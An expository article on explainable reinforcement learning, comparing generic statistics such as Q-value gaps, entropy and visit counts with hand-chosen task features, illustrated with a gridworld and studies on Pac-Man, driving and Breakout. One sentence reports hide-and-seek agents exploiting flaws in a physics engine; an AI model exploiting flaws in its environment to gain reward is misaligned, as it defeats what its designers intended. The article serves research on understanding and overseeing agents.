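# Explaining reinforcement learning agents without task-specific features

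## What an explanation of a trained agent consists of, and where task knowledge enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can from its environment. Training produces a rule that selects an action in every situation. The rule encodes which action is preferable but not why. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) describe the reasons as lost during training. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to give people a usable account of what such an agent does.

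Any explanation of a trained agent needs a vocabulary. Someone who knows a strategy game can describe an agent by its distance to the enemy base, which players will understand immediately but which doesn't apply to a robot arm. An explanation can instead use quantities that every task supplies, or a vocabulary that a program derives from data. People disagree about how much an explanation loses without task-specific terms, partly because they use the same words for different claims.

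### A gridworld with one hazard

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A six-cell grid can illustrate all five parts.

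| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| corner | ledge | goal |
| start | lava | nook |

The agent begins at the start and can move up, down, left or right. Entering the goal earns 1, entering the lava earns −1, and either one ends the run. All other moves earn 0, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9.

A policy, written $\pi$, gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The best policy here goes up, right, right. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, so the return of this route is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$, which is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 in the corner and 1 on the ledge. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following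 the policy afterwards. On the ledge, the Q-values are 1 for right, 0.9 for up (which bumps into the wall), 0.81 for left and −1 for down.

The Q-value gap, the difference between the best and worst of these numbers, is 2 on the ledge but only 0.171 in the corner, where the worst available move merely wastes time. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses this gap to decide which moments of an agent's behaviour are important enough to show to a person. In the grid, it would pick out the ledge and the start, the two cells on the agent's route that touch the lava, and skip the corner. Computing the gap requires no knowledge of lava, but a reader who sees only the number 2 can't tell that lava is the reason for it.

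A learning agent does not begin with these values. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it starts from a guess and after each step applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that $\alpha$ is one half, and that the agent happens to take the safe route every time. After one run only the last move has any value (0.5). The middle move gets some on the second run, and the opening move, up from the start, on the third. This is one source of the field's difficulties: a decisive action may earn no reward itself. In larger tasks a neural network approximates $Q$ or $\pi$, and the values that an explanation draws on are the network's estimates, which can be wrong.

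A trace is the record of one run. Here it would be: start, up, 0; corner, right, 0; ledge, right, 1. One can also log internal quantities, such as action probabilities and value estimates, and count visits over many traces. In a hundred runs, the trained agent would visit the ledge 100 times and the nook 0 times.

### What researchers try to explain

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what the method explains and how. A method can explain the whole policy, one sequence of interaction, or one action in one state. The survey counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and 13 on sequences. Saulières suspects that this imbalance is inherited from research on classifiers, where there are no sequences and a method explains either a single decision or the whole model.

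Neither question covers where the vocabulary came from, so the survey groups together methods that differ completely on this point. Among those that redraw a policy as a graph of abstract states, one finds the states by clustering, while three others build them from predicates a person defined in advance. Among those that explain an action through a causal model of the environment, some learn the model and others start from one drawn by hand. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) merges the categories of three surveys, including this one, into five targets of explanation: action, trajectory, policy, the agent's objectives and its learning process. These targets also leave out the source of the vocabulary. Because that source varies within the existing categories, one has to examine each method to identify it.

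### Four steps, and a way in at each

*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) divides summarizing into representing the states, extracting the ones worth showing, and designing the interface that shows them to a person. Behaviour has to be recorded first, which makes four steps: record behaviour, describe it in features, select or group what matters, and present the result.

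Task knowledge can enter even when runs are recorded, because somebody decides where the runs begin, how many there are and what counts as a state. Runs from the start cell will never show what the agent would do in the nook, so anyone who thinks the nook matters has to put the agent there. The Pac-Man agents that Amir and Amir summarised perceived the game through seven high-level features taken from earlier work on it, and their Q-values were weighted sums of those features. The gap formula is therefore generic, but the Q-values it was applied to already depended on knowledge of Pac-Man.

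The describing step can render the same log entry as "ledge, gap 2, 100 visits" or as "beside the lava, one move from the goal." Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) need the second, wordier kind in *SySLLM* because a language model writes their summary. They worked in MiniGrid, a family of small gridworlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and wrote a rule-based captioner that turns what the agent observes and does into sentences. Their prompt also describes the environment and the agent's task. Readers can inspect the task knowledge in this pipeline because it is written out explicitly.

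Task knowledge is easier to miss in selection and grouping. A variant of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm avoids showing near-duplicates, so it needs a distance between states, and whoever chooses that distance decides what counts as the same situation. Amir and Amir assume that a distance is available and suggest Euclidean distance where states are lists of features. In the grid, that puts the ledge closer to the corner than to the nook. But the ledge and the nook both touch the lava and the goal, so a person worried about accidents would group them together.

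Someone then has to interpret the output. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to compress stretches of behaviour into discrete codes and grouped the codes into clusters. For Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, the algorithm produced numbered clusters. The label "filling oxygen" on cluster 9 came from a person interpreting the frames, who had to know that the submarine needs to refill. When the output is an unlabelled video clip, viewers have to interpret it themselves. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge in a footnote that their visual summaries are not themselves explanations, but let users interpret what they watch.

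### What "domain-agnostic" can mean

Sequeira and Gervasio call their framework domain-agnostic and contrast it with systems that need a great deal of domain knowledge. One such system, a training assistant for operators, needed justifications taken from manuals or experts. "Domain-agnostic" can refer to at least four separate claims, and a method may meet one without meeting the others.

A method is independent of the learning algorithm if it works however the agent was trained. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) claim a strong form of this independence in *Beyond Rewards*, which analyses groups of agents using only recorded states and actions, without access to their policies, internal states or a reward signal. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), a toolkit for agents with neural networks, is only partly independent. It covers four families of algorithms, but each algorithm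 exposes only some of the data and so permits only some of the analyses. For example, Sequeira and Gervasio would prefer to compute their riskiness score from the Q-value gap, but the algorithm they used learns action probabilities directly, so they used the difference in probability between the two most probable actions instead. Riskiness scores can therefore measure different things for agents trained with different algorithms.

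An explanation method is independent of the observation type if it works whether the agent receives images, coordinates or symbols. Saliency maps, which colour the pixels that most influence a decision, do not meet this condition because they require an image. Sequeira and Gervasio claim this independence for their 2020 framework, but visit counts require states that recur. States recur constantly in a six-cell grid, but an agent with camera input may never receive exactly the same observation twice.

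Most readers will take the label to mean independence of the environment, with no features, rules or settings made for one task. A method can have this without being independent of the algorithm, or the other way round. SySLLM works with any training method because it needs only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, but its captioner is written for MiniGrid's grid of objects. The Q-value gap has a formula that contains nothing specific to an environment, but it can't be computed for an agent that has no Q-values.

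Independence from the audience gets the least attention. Amir and colleagues expect a good summary to depend on what its reader wants to do, such as choose between agents or work alongside one, and they note that people and agents probably represent the same situation differently. The operators' training assistant had separate templates for novice, intermediate and advanced users. Using a generic pipeline that gives everyone the same clips means assuming that such differences are small. The literature seldom provides the data to test this assumption, since Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers in the field included a user study of their method.

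### Three things that can carry over

Claims of generality usually rest on results from several environments. What such results show depends on what was supposed to carry over.

Method transfer means that rerunning the same procedure in a new environment produces a useful explanation there. Rishav and colleagues call their approach adaptable to diverse environments "with minimal modifications" and support this with results from Seaquest, a simulated running cheetah and a small grid with lava. These results are evidence of method transfer, with some retuning. The team adjusted a parameter that weighs the distance between codes against how often one code follows another until people could interpret the clusters. Its values were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 in the three environments. Each environment also got its own clusters and labels, such as "leaping forward" for the cheetah, which doesn't apply to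 the submarine in Seaquest.

Explanation transfer is a stricter requirement than method transfer, because an explanation fitted in one environment has to remain true of the agent in another. Suppose a summary of the gridworld agent reads "heads for the goal and keeps off the lava". If the lava and the corner are swapped, an agent that had only memorised "up, right, right" walks into the lava on its first move, and the summary is no longer accurate. Rerunning a pipeline with good method transfer would not reveal this error, because it would produce a new, accurate summary of the failure. Admoni and colleagues tested seven agents in five MiniGrid environments, with a separate log of 50 episodes and a separate summary for each agent, so the summaries don't show whether any of them would hold for the same agent in another environment.

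The raw Q-value gap can rank moments within one task, but it cannot be used to judge whether a choice in one game matters more than a choice in another, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the grid by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the gap on the ledge from 2 to 20. Rescaling removes the factor of ten but creates another problem. Sequeira and Gervasio scale their value score so that the highest estimate in a task's traces gets the maximum score. As a result, even an agent that does badly throughout will have moments with a perfect score.

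### Why people want generic pipelines

Omidshafiei and colleagues observe that insight into how agents interact has often come from manual inspection, or from statistics that experts defined for one domain, such as the range and frequency of passes in simulated football. Somebody has to repeat this work for every new task, which is the plainest reason to avoid relying on task knowledge.

Another difficulty with new tasks is that nobody may know yet what to look for. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned to exploit flaws in the physics engine, and researchers discovered this by inspecting trajectories. A list of features written beforehand would probably not have included an exploit that no one had thought of.

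People also want to compare agents, and agents with similar returns can behave differently. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained three agents together on a landscape with three equally distant hills and repeated the training 50 times. They picked two repetitions with similar final returns and found that the agents had settled on different hills. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, found existing summary methods limited for telling agents apart. The need to compare agents supports generic features less than it seems to, because two agents in the same task can share a hand-made vocabulary. Only comparisons across tasks need a common generic vocabulary, and those are also the comparisons where it is most doubtful that scores are comparable.

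Researchers have tried four approaches. The first uses generic statistics to score the moments of a trace from visit counts, action probabilities and value estimates, as Sequeira and Gervasio's interestingness dimensions do. In the second, people who know the task choose the features by hand. They may even write a behaviour measure, a function that gives each policy a number for how strongly it shows some behaviour. The third learns features by training a model on trajectories. The model groups similar stretches of behaviour, and a person names the groups. The fourth gives a language model a transcript of the agent's runs in words and has it write the summary.

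## The case for generic statistics of interaction

Most of the data needed for a generic explanation is a by-product of reinforcement learning. Training produces value estimates or action probabilities, and a program can count visits to each state while the agent runs. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, proposed building explanations from such data. Nobody has to label examples, write out the rules of the game or guess beforehand which situations will matter.

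These data also describe the task as the agent has learned it, which a hand-made feature can't do. The distance to the lava is the same whether or not the agent has learned that lava is harmful, but the agent's value estimates differ, so they can show what it has failed to learn.

### Ranking moments by the Q-value gap

The Q-value gap is older than explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996, and researchers later used it to decide when a trained agent that can give only a limited amount of advice should help a learner. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Amir and Amir uses it to build a summary in one pass over simulated games. In their experiments, each agent played 50 games of Pac-Man, and the summary held up to five clips of 40 states each. The algorithm computes the gap at every step. Any state can have a clip until the summary is full. After that, a new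 state's clip replaces the one with the smallest gap, but only if the new state's gap is larger. The algorithm waits ten steps before saving a clip, so viewers see the 29 states before the important state, the state itself and the ten states after it.

To keep the clips from overlapping, the algorithm skips the 50 states after each one it selects. A moderately important moment can therefore exclude a more important one that comes 20 steps later. Amir and Amir chose the one-pass design because it saves time and memory and can run during the agent's training.

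Ranking by the gap alone may fill all five places with the same kind of emergency. The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, instead compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state if the new gap is larger. A less important moment can then stay in the summary as long as no similar moment has a larger gap.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. Their odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, the diversity variant raised the odds about fourfold over plain HIGHLIGHTS for the hardest pair, the two weaker agents. The selection rule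 doesn't refer to ghosts or pellets, yet the clips of the best agent showed it luring ghosts and eating them. The Q-values were based on features of the game, so the result is better evidence for the rule than for doing without task knowledge altogether.

The gap's weakness is that it depends on the worst action, however absurd. When an agent has many actions, at least one is nearly always terrible, so the gap will be large even if the agent would never take that action. Amir and Amir raise this problem themselves and suggest using the variance of the Q-values or a measure of regret instead.

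### States where few actions will do

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. A state is critical if

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a) > t,$$

where $t$ is a threshold. The left-hand side is the price of acting at random. On the ledge of the six-cell grid, where one move in four is fatal, it comes to 0.57. On a narrow plank where one move earns 1 and the other three lead into lava, it would be 1.5. The best-minus-worst gap is 2 in both places, so it can't tell a state with one bad option from a state with one good option.

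Huang and colleagues also define critical states for agents without Q-values, using the entropy of the action probabilities, $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$. Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if its entropy falls below a threshold, because the agent then strongly prefers a few actions.

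This definition fails for many ordinary agents. Training for reward alone can produce an almost deterministic policy, which has low entropy everywhere and would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. Such an agent acts randomly wherever randomness costs it little, so a drop in entropy marks a choice that matters. Even then, they found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy can collect the entropy bonus through quirks of the simulator. If the simulator cuts every extreme steering command back to the same limit, for example, a policy can spread its probability over many commands that all have the same effect.

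For a simulated car on a highway, Huang and colleagues divided the steering range into 200 actions, recorded 10,000 steps and kept the most critical tenth of the states. They sorted these into ten clusters and showed people the most critical state from each. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV needs somebody to supply a distance between states, but they took theirs from the output of the last hidden layer of the agent's network, so two states count as similar if the network represents them similarly. This way of getting variety is generic, although if the network confuses two kinds of traffic, both may end up in one cluster.

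Huang and colleagues defend showing only critical states by considering each situation a supervisor can face. If the supervisor thinks the choice doesn't matter, they have no reason to intervene. If both the supervisor and the agent consider the choice critical, the supervisor has already seen and approved what the agent does. The remaining danger is in states that only the supervisor considers critical, and there the supervisor should take control.

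On this argument, one of the main objections to value estimates becomes a reason for using them. Amir and Amir list it as a limitation that a poor agent may not recognise the states people find important. Huang and colleagues want viewers to look for this mismatch. In the grid, suppose that a Q-learning agent whose estimates started at zero happens to take the safe route on every training run. It never touches the lava, so its estimate for entering the lava stays at zero. The gaps settle at 1 on the ledge, 0.9 in the corner and 0.81 at the start, compared with 2, 0.171 and 1.81 for a fully informed agent. A summary with two places would show the corner, where no move is dangerous, and omit the start, where one move is fatal. A viewer who knows about lava could spot the mistake.

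In their main study, 60 people judged two driving policies that crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640. The less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. People who had seen the critical states said significantly more often that they would take control from the less trained policy than from the other. People who had watched a minute of driving, or randomly chosen states, did not make this distinction. Answers to a question about trust showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not significant.

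The method relies heavily on the viewer. Huang and colleagues concede that the viewer must know the task and infer from a few examples which other states the agent would treat as critical. The selection of states is generic, but a viewer who did not know about lava would learn little from the missing clip.

### Counting visits, actions and outcomes

A value gap picks out moments of one kind, in which a mistake would be expensive. In their 2020 framework, Sequeira and Gervasio added other reasons for finding a moment interesting. The agent keeps three counts: $n(s)$, the number of visits to a state, $n(s,a)$, the number of times it took action $a$ there, and $n(s,a,s')$, the number of times state $s'$ followed. From these the program estimates how the environment behaves,

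$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)},$$

and it takes the value estimates $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$ from the learning algorithm. Everything else in the framework is a calculation on these tables.

The simplest calculation sorts states by how often the agent visits them. Common states show typical behaviour. A state may be rare because the agent has explored it too little, because it seldom arises, or because it penalised the agent so heavily that the agent has avoided it since. The count can't distinguish these causes. In the grid, a trained agent has no recent visits to the lava because it learned to avoid it, and none to the nook because no route from the start leads there.

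Much depends on which runs go into the tables, and Sequeira and Gervasio leave that to the user. Data from training preserve the difficulties that the agent had while learning. Data from afterwards are more faithful to the finished policy. The choice matters especially for execution certainty, their measure of how predictable the agent is in a given state. They estimate the action probabilities as $\hat\pi(a \mid s)=n(s,a)/n(s)$ and compute the entropy, divided by its maximum:

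$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln |A|}\sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \hat\pi(a\mid s).$$

The result, called evenness, is 0 if the agent always took the same action and 1 if it took all actions equally often. Suppose that during training the agent made each of the four moves 25 times in the corner, while on the ledge it went right 97 times and made each other move once. The evenness is 1 in the corner and 0.12 on the ledge. Across a hundred runs after training, it is 0 in both cells, so it no longer distinguishes them. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that very predictable agents provide little information for their framework to analyze.

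Another analysis looks for local extremes of value. A state $s$ is a local minimum if $V(s)\le V(s')$ for every recorded next state $s'$, and a local maximum if $V(s)\ge V(s')$ for all of them. Minima tend to be difficult situations and maxima favourable ones. For the finished agent, the start of the grid is a minimum because its only recorded next state is the corner, which has a higher value. The ledge is a maximum because nothing remains to be earned after the goal. If the tables also include a training run that went from the start into the lava, the start is no longer a minimum, because the lava ends the run and so has a value of zero, which is less than the start's 0.81. The list of "difficult situations" can therefore change even when the agent's policy and values stay the same.

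The last of the four analyses connects such extremes into a sequence, to show how the agent gets out of trouble. It treats states as points in a network and searches for the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum. Each step has a probability $q$, which is the estimated chance that the agent takes the action, multiplied by the estimated chance that the action leads to the next state. For a path of $n$ steps, the paper prints the probability of the whole path as a sum:

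$$q_1+q_2+\dots+q_n.$$

This can't be right. In the grid, the finished agent goes from the start to the ledge in two moves, each with probability 1, so the formula gives 2. It would also tend to favour long paths, since every additional step adds to the total. The correct probability is the product:

$$q_1\times q_2\times\dots\times q_n.$$

The sum may be left over from the search procedure. Sequeira and Gervasio use a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, which adds up weights along a route and finds the most probable path if each step's weight is the negative logarithm of its probability. To choose among possible endpoints, they multiply the path's probability by the endpoint's value. This works when values are positive, but if all the endpoints had the same negative value, the rule would select the least likely path.

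An appendix adds elements that need only slightly more bookkeeping. They include situations the agent met early on but not recently, states whose value it still predicted poorly, and "contradictions", where the values of the actions are out of proportion to their immediate rewards. Contradictions are good candidates for explanation because an observer who judges by immediate reward would expect a different action.

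The program presents an element as a short clip with equal time before and after the chosen moment. Sequeira and Gervasio added a fade at each end because viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of the clip mattered. They state in a footnote that the clips are not explanations, which is also true of the elements. They also state that the analyses are not direct claims about faults in the agent's training and don't include a remedy. The elements show viewers where to look, but viewers still have to work out why the agent behaved as it did. In their user study with the game Frogger, no single element gave viewers an accurate picture of every agent.

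### Seven scores for agents with neural networks

Tables of counts suit small tasks where the same states recur. For agents with neural networks, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) replaces the tables with quantities read from the networks, and describes five scores for an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II. *IxDRL* extends the set to seven. Each score is a number between −1 and 1, computed at every step of a trace. Sequeira and Gervasio designed the scores to use only information available up to that step, so that a program could warn an operator while the agent is running.

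Value measures how good the agent's situation is by its own estimate:

$$\mathcal{V}(t)=2V_{[0,1]}(s_t)-1.$$

Here $V_{[0,1]}$ is the value estimate, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in all the traces is 0 and the highest is 1. High scores suggest that the agent is close to its goals. The range over all traces isn't known until they have ended, so a live system would have to use the range from earlier runs.

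Goal conduciveness follows the direction in which value is moving:

$$\mathcal{G}(t)=\sin\Bigl(\arctan\bigl(\rho\,\tfrac{d}{dt}V_{[0,1]}(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The program estimates the slope from three recent values, multiplies it by $\rho=100$ and takes the sine of the arctangent to keep the result within the permitted range. A positive score means the agent's prospects are improving, and a sudden drop may indicate an outside event that an operator should check. The multiplier makes the score very sensitive. If value rises by one per cent of its range per step, the score is already 0.71, and at ten per cent it is above 0.99, so moderate and dramatic changes look almost the same.

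Confidence turns the evenness measure round:

$$\mathcal{C}(t)=1-2J\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr),$$

where $J$ is the normalised entropy of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions. An agent that puts all its probability on one action scores 1, and an agent that is indifferent among all actions scores −1. Sequeira and Gervasio read low confidence as an opportunity to ask a person for guidance, or as a sign that the agent needs more training. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the toolkit uses a different measure of spread.

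Incongruity compares what happened with what the agent's estimates predicted:

$$\mathcal{I}(t)=r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_t)-V^\pi(s_{t-1}).$$

This is the temporal-difference error that many learning algorithms already compute, and the toolkit divides it by the range of rewards in the task. In the grid, when a fully trained agent moves from the corner to the ledge, the error is $0+0.9\times 1-0.9=0$, so the move is unsurprising. If the goal suddenly gave no reward, the last move would produce an error of −1, or −0.5 after division by the reward range of 2. An operator could use such a jump to detect that the environment has changed since training.

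Riskiness is meant to capture how much worse the outcome could be if the agent chose wrongly. The published substitute for the Q-value gap is

$$\mathcal{R}(t)=2\Bigl(\max_{a_1}\pi(a_1\mid s_t)-\max_{a_2\neq a_1}\pi(a_2\mid s_t)\Bigr)-1.$$

The riskiness formula ignores the least probable action, although Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that it may help to find situations in which one action is particularly undesirable. Consider an agent that gives a probability of one third to each of three safe moves and zero to a fatal one. The two highest probabilities are equal, so riskiness takes its lowest possible value, −1, even though one of the moves is fatal. Riskiness is high when one action is much more probable than the others, which is much closer to confidence than to risk. It is also unclear where they applied the formula. The 2022 paper gives the same formula for its StarCraft agent, which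 has no Q-values, but the Breakout agent in *IxDRL* does learn Q-values, so the actual gap in Q-values would have been available there.

Stochasticity needs an algorithm that learns a whole distribution of possible returns for each action, rather than a single expected return. Write $Q_a$ for that distribution, divided into $K$ possible values, and $c_k$ for the probability of getting the $k$-th value or a lower one. The dispersion of the distribution is

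$$D(Q_a)=\frac{2}{K-1}\sum_k \min(c_k,\,1-c_k),$$

which is 0 if all the probability sits on one value and 1 if half of it sits at each end of the scale. The score averages over the actions:

$$\mathcal{S}(t)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\bigl(1-4\,\lvert D(Q_a)-0.5\rvert\bigr).$$

A high score marks places where the same action can lead to different results. The score peaks at a dispersion of one half, which corresponds to a roughly even spread over all values. It misses the most extreme gambles, because an action with equal chances of the best and the worst possible return has a dispersion of 1 and scores −1, the same as an action whose outcome is certain.

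Familiarity takes over the role of the visit counts. The learning algorithm trains $K$ separate models to predict what the agent will observe next, usually on different samples of its experience. The score measures how well their predictions agree:

$$\mathcal{F}(t)=1-\frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} d\bigl(s^i_{t+1},s^j_{t+1}\bigr),$$

where $s^i_{t+1}$ is the prediction of model $i$ and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. Models that have seen plenty of data from a region should make similar predictions there, and in unexplored regions they will tend to disagree. This solves the problem that an agent with a camera may never receive the same image twice. The cost is that the agent has to come with such a set of models, and of the three agents in *IxDRL* only the one controlling a simulated hopping robot did.

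### A thousand traces of Breakout

Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether the scores can distinguish different kinds of behaviour without game-specific features. They used the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and recorded 1,000 traces of a trained agent, each ending when it lost a life. Because the traces varied widely in length, they averaged each of the six available scores over the whole trace. They then measured the distances between the resulting sets of averages and ran a clustering algorithm, stopping at five clusters.

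| Cluster | Traces | Lives | Points in the trace | Length in steps | What the traces show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 3.53 ± 0.75 | 11.53 ± 13.47 | 247.92 ± 238.26 | early in the game, little progress |
| 1 | 226 | 3.72 ± 0.45 | 318.42 ± 28.82 | 2878.58 ± 1131.26 | early in the game, good progress |
| 2 | 70 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 359.00 ± 0.00 | 740.00 ± 0.00 | ball destroys the wall from above |
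| 3 | 190 | 0.33 ± 0.47 | 29.28 ± 15.23 | 331.82 ± 181.09 | few bricks left, last lives lost |
| 4 | 63 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 37.00 ± 0.00 | 166.00 ± 0.00 | ball lost low on the right side |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations. These clusters are the most impressive result for generic statistics in *IxDRL*. The agent averaged 110 points per trace, but that average doesn't describe any of the five clusters. Traces in clusters 0 and 1 both begin early in the game with most lives intact, yet the agent usually fails quickly in cluster 0 and clears much of the wall in cluster 1. A developer could go directly to the failures in cluster 0 to investigate what went wrong.

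Clusters 2 and 4 are much weaker evidence. The agent earned 359 points in 740 steps in all 70 traces in cluster 2, and 37 points in 166 steps in all 63 traces in cluster 4. Sequeira and Gervasio remark that its behaviour follows exactly the same pattern within each cluster. The traces in each are therefore probably near-identical repeats, as one would expect from a predictable agent in a game with little randomness. Almost any set of scores would group near-identical traces together. These 133 traces may amount to only two independent examples, so the real test of the method is how it sorted the other 867.

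The measures used to cluster those traces also depend partly on points. Sequeira and Gervasio stress that the clustering used no external information such as game scores or remaining lives, but in Breakout the agent's reward and the points both come from destroying bricks. Value estimates future reward, and incongruity includes the current reward directly. The clusters differ mainly in value and stochasticity, so a good part of the result may be that the agent's estimates predict how well it is about to do. That is useful to know, but it falls short of discovering distinct strategies.

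Cluster 2 also, oddly, has the highest stochasticity score of the five, even though its traces appear to be copies of each other. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that this is because the paddle has no effect while the ball bounces around above the wall, and the agent receives rewards at moments that look alike to it. On this account, the score reflects how unpredictable the game is from the agent's limited point of view, even when the game plays out the same way every time.

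### The same statistics in recent work

The early methods are still in use. HIGHLIGHTS summaries are the baseline in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025), and other researchers have modified the gap itself. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) starts from the objection that a large gap means less when the agent has several good actions to choose from. It adds a term for closeness to the goal,

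$$r(s)=\frac{V(s)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}},$$

and ranks whole trajectories, a step that Amir and Amir had proposed in 2018. The new term needs no map of the environment because it treats a high value as a sign that the goal is near. It also changes which dangers stand out. Along the agent's route through the grid, the term is 1 on the ledge and 0 at the start, although one wrong move from either cell ends in the lava.

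Two other methods use the spread of an agent's actions to find critical states for purposes other than explanation. *CARL* (2025) concentrates training on the decisions that matter most. Its agents have an unlimited range of possible actions, so it estimates the entropy from samples. *DiVeR* (2026) is for robots whose policy turns images and instructions into movements. It samples several candidate movements from the policy and measures how much they vary in the network's internal representation. The candidates lie close together while the arm moves through free space and spread out just before it grasps an object. The variance indicates where choosing carefully among the candidates is most likely to help.

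Both methods identify critical states by a wide spread of actions, whereas Huang and colleagues look for a narrow spread. The conflict probably comes from how the agents were trained. Soft actor-critic rewards an agent for acting randomly when the choice hardly matters, so a wide spread indicates an unimportant choice. Without such a reward, a wide spread can mean that the agent has not learned which of several plausible actions is best. Sequeira and Gervasio's confidence score follows this second interpretation, since it treats high entropy as a reason to ask for help. Entropy can be computed for all of these agents without knowing anything about their tasks, but interpreting it requires knowing which training objective produced the policy.

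## The case for features chosen by people who know the task

In the six-cell grid, a reader who sees a Q-value gap still has to work out that a choice matters because of the lava. People who favour hand-chosen features want the designer of the explanation to identify such reasons in advance.

The best argument for these features is that nobody can compute the word "lava" from interaction data. Suppose the six cells were six conditions of a patient, the four moves were four treatments and the lava was a fatal overdose, with the same transitions and rewards. Every visit count, entropy and Q-value would stay the same, and so would any score calculated from them, but the right explanation would change from "it keeps off the lava" to "it avoids an overdose". Since the data are identical, no calculation on them can produce the right words for both cases, so either the designer has to supply the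 concepts beforehand or the reader has to supply them afterwards.

Readers can often supply task-specific features themselves when they are watching a video game they know, but they will struggle if the state is a list of blood measurements. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes an explanation as the causes of an event that the person asking does not already know. On that view, a cause stated in terms the person can't follow explains nothing to them, however accurate it is. Madumal and colleagues also state an agent's goals through the variables that lead directly to reward, such as enemy units destroyed, rather than through the rewards themselves, which are merely numbers.

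### Conditions and causes in the task's own terms

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) presented a system that describes a robot's policy and answers questions about it. The system describes states with binary classifiers, each of which decides whether one concept applies. In the grid, a designer might write two, "next to the lava" and "next to the goal". The answer to "when does the agent go right?" would then be "when it is next to the goal, or when it is not next to the lava". This condition holds in the corner and on the ledge, where the agent goes right, and is false at the start, where it goes up. The system doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, and it worked with hand-written controllers as well as with tabular and deep reinforcement learning, but each new task needs its own classifiers.

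In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built PolicyExplainer, a visual interface for questioning an agent. They assume that every state is a list of features that a domain expert understands. One of their agents recommends drugs for simulated HIV patients using six such features, including the amount of free virus and the immune response. The program fits a decision tree to the agent's choices and answers "why this action?" with the state's path through the tree. For "why not that one?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action and shows both sets of conditions. The trees reproduced at least 99% of the agents' choices.

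In another task used by Mishra and colleagues, a robot has room for two boxes but carries only one at a time. PolicyExplainer shows that the robot picks up a box only when its remaining capacity is two. A reader can understand the whole behavior from that one condition, but only because "remaining capacity" was already a feature of the state. Mishra and colleagues left out tasks in which the agent's input is pixels, because learning interpretable features from pixels was an open problem.

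An explanation in familiar terms can still be hard to understand. Ten students compared PolicyExplainer's diagrams with text from Hayes and Shah's method, which listed every condition for an action. They rated the diagrams much easier to understand, and some gave up on the text. The study was small, but both interfaces described the same task using task-specific features, so the vocabulary can't account for the difference.

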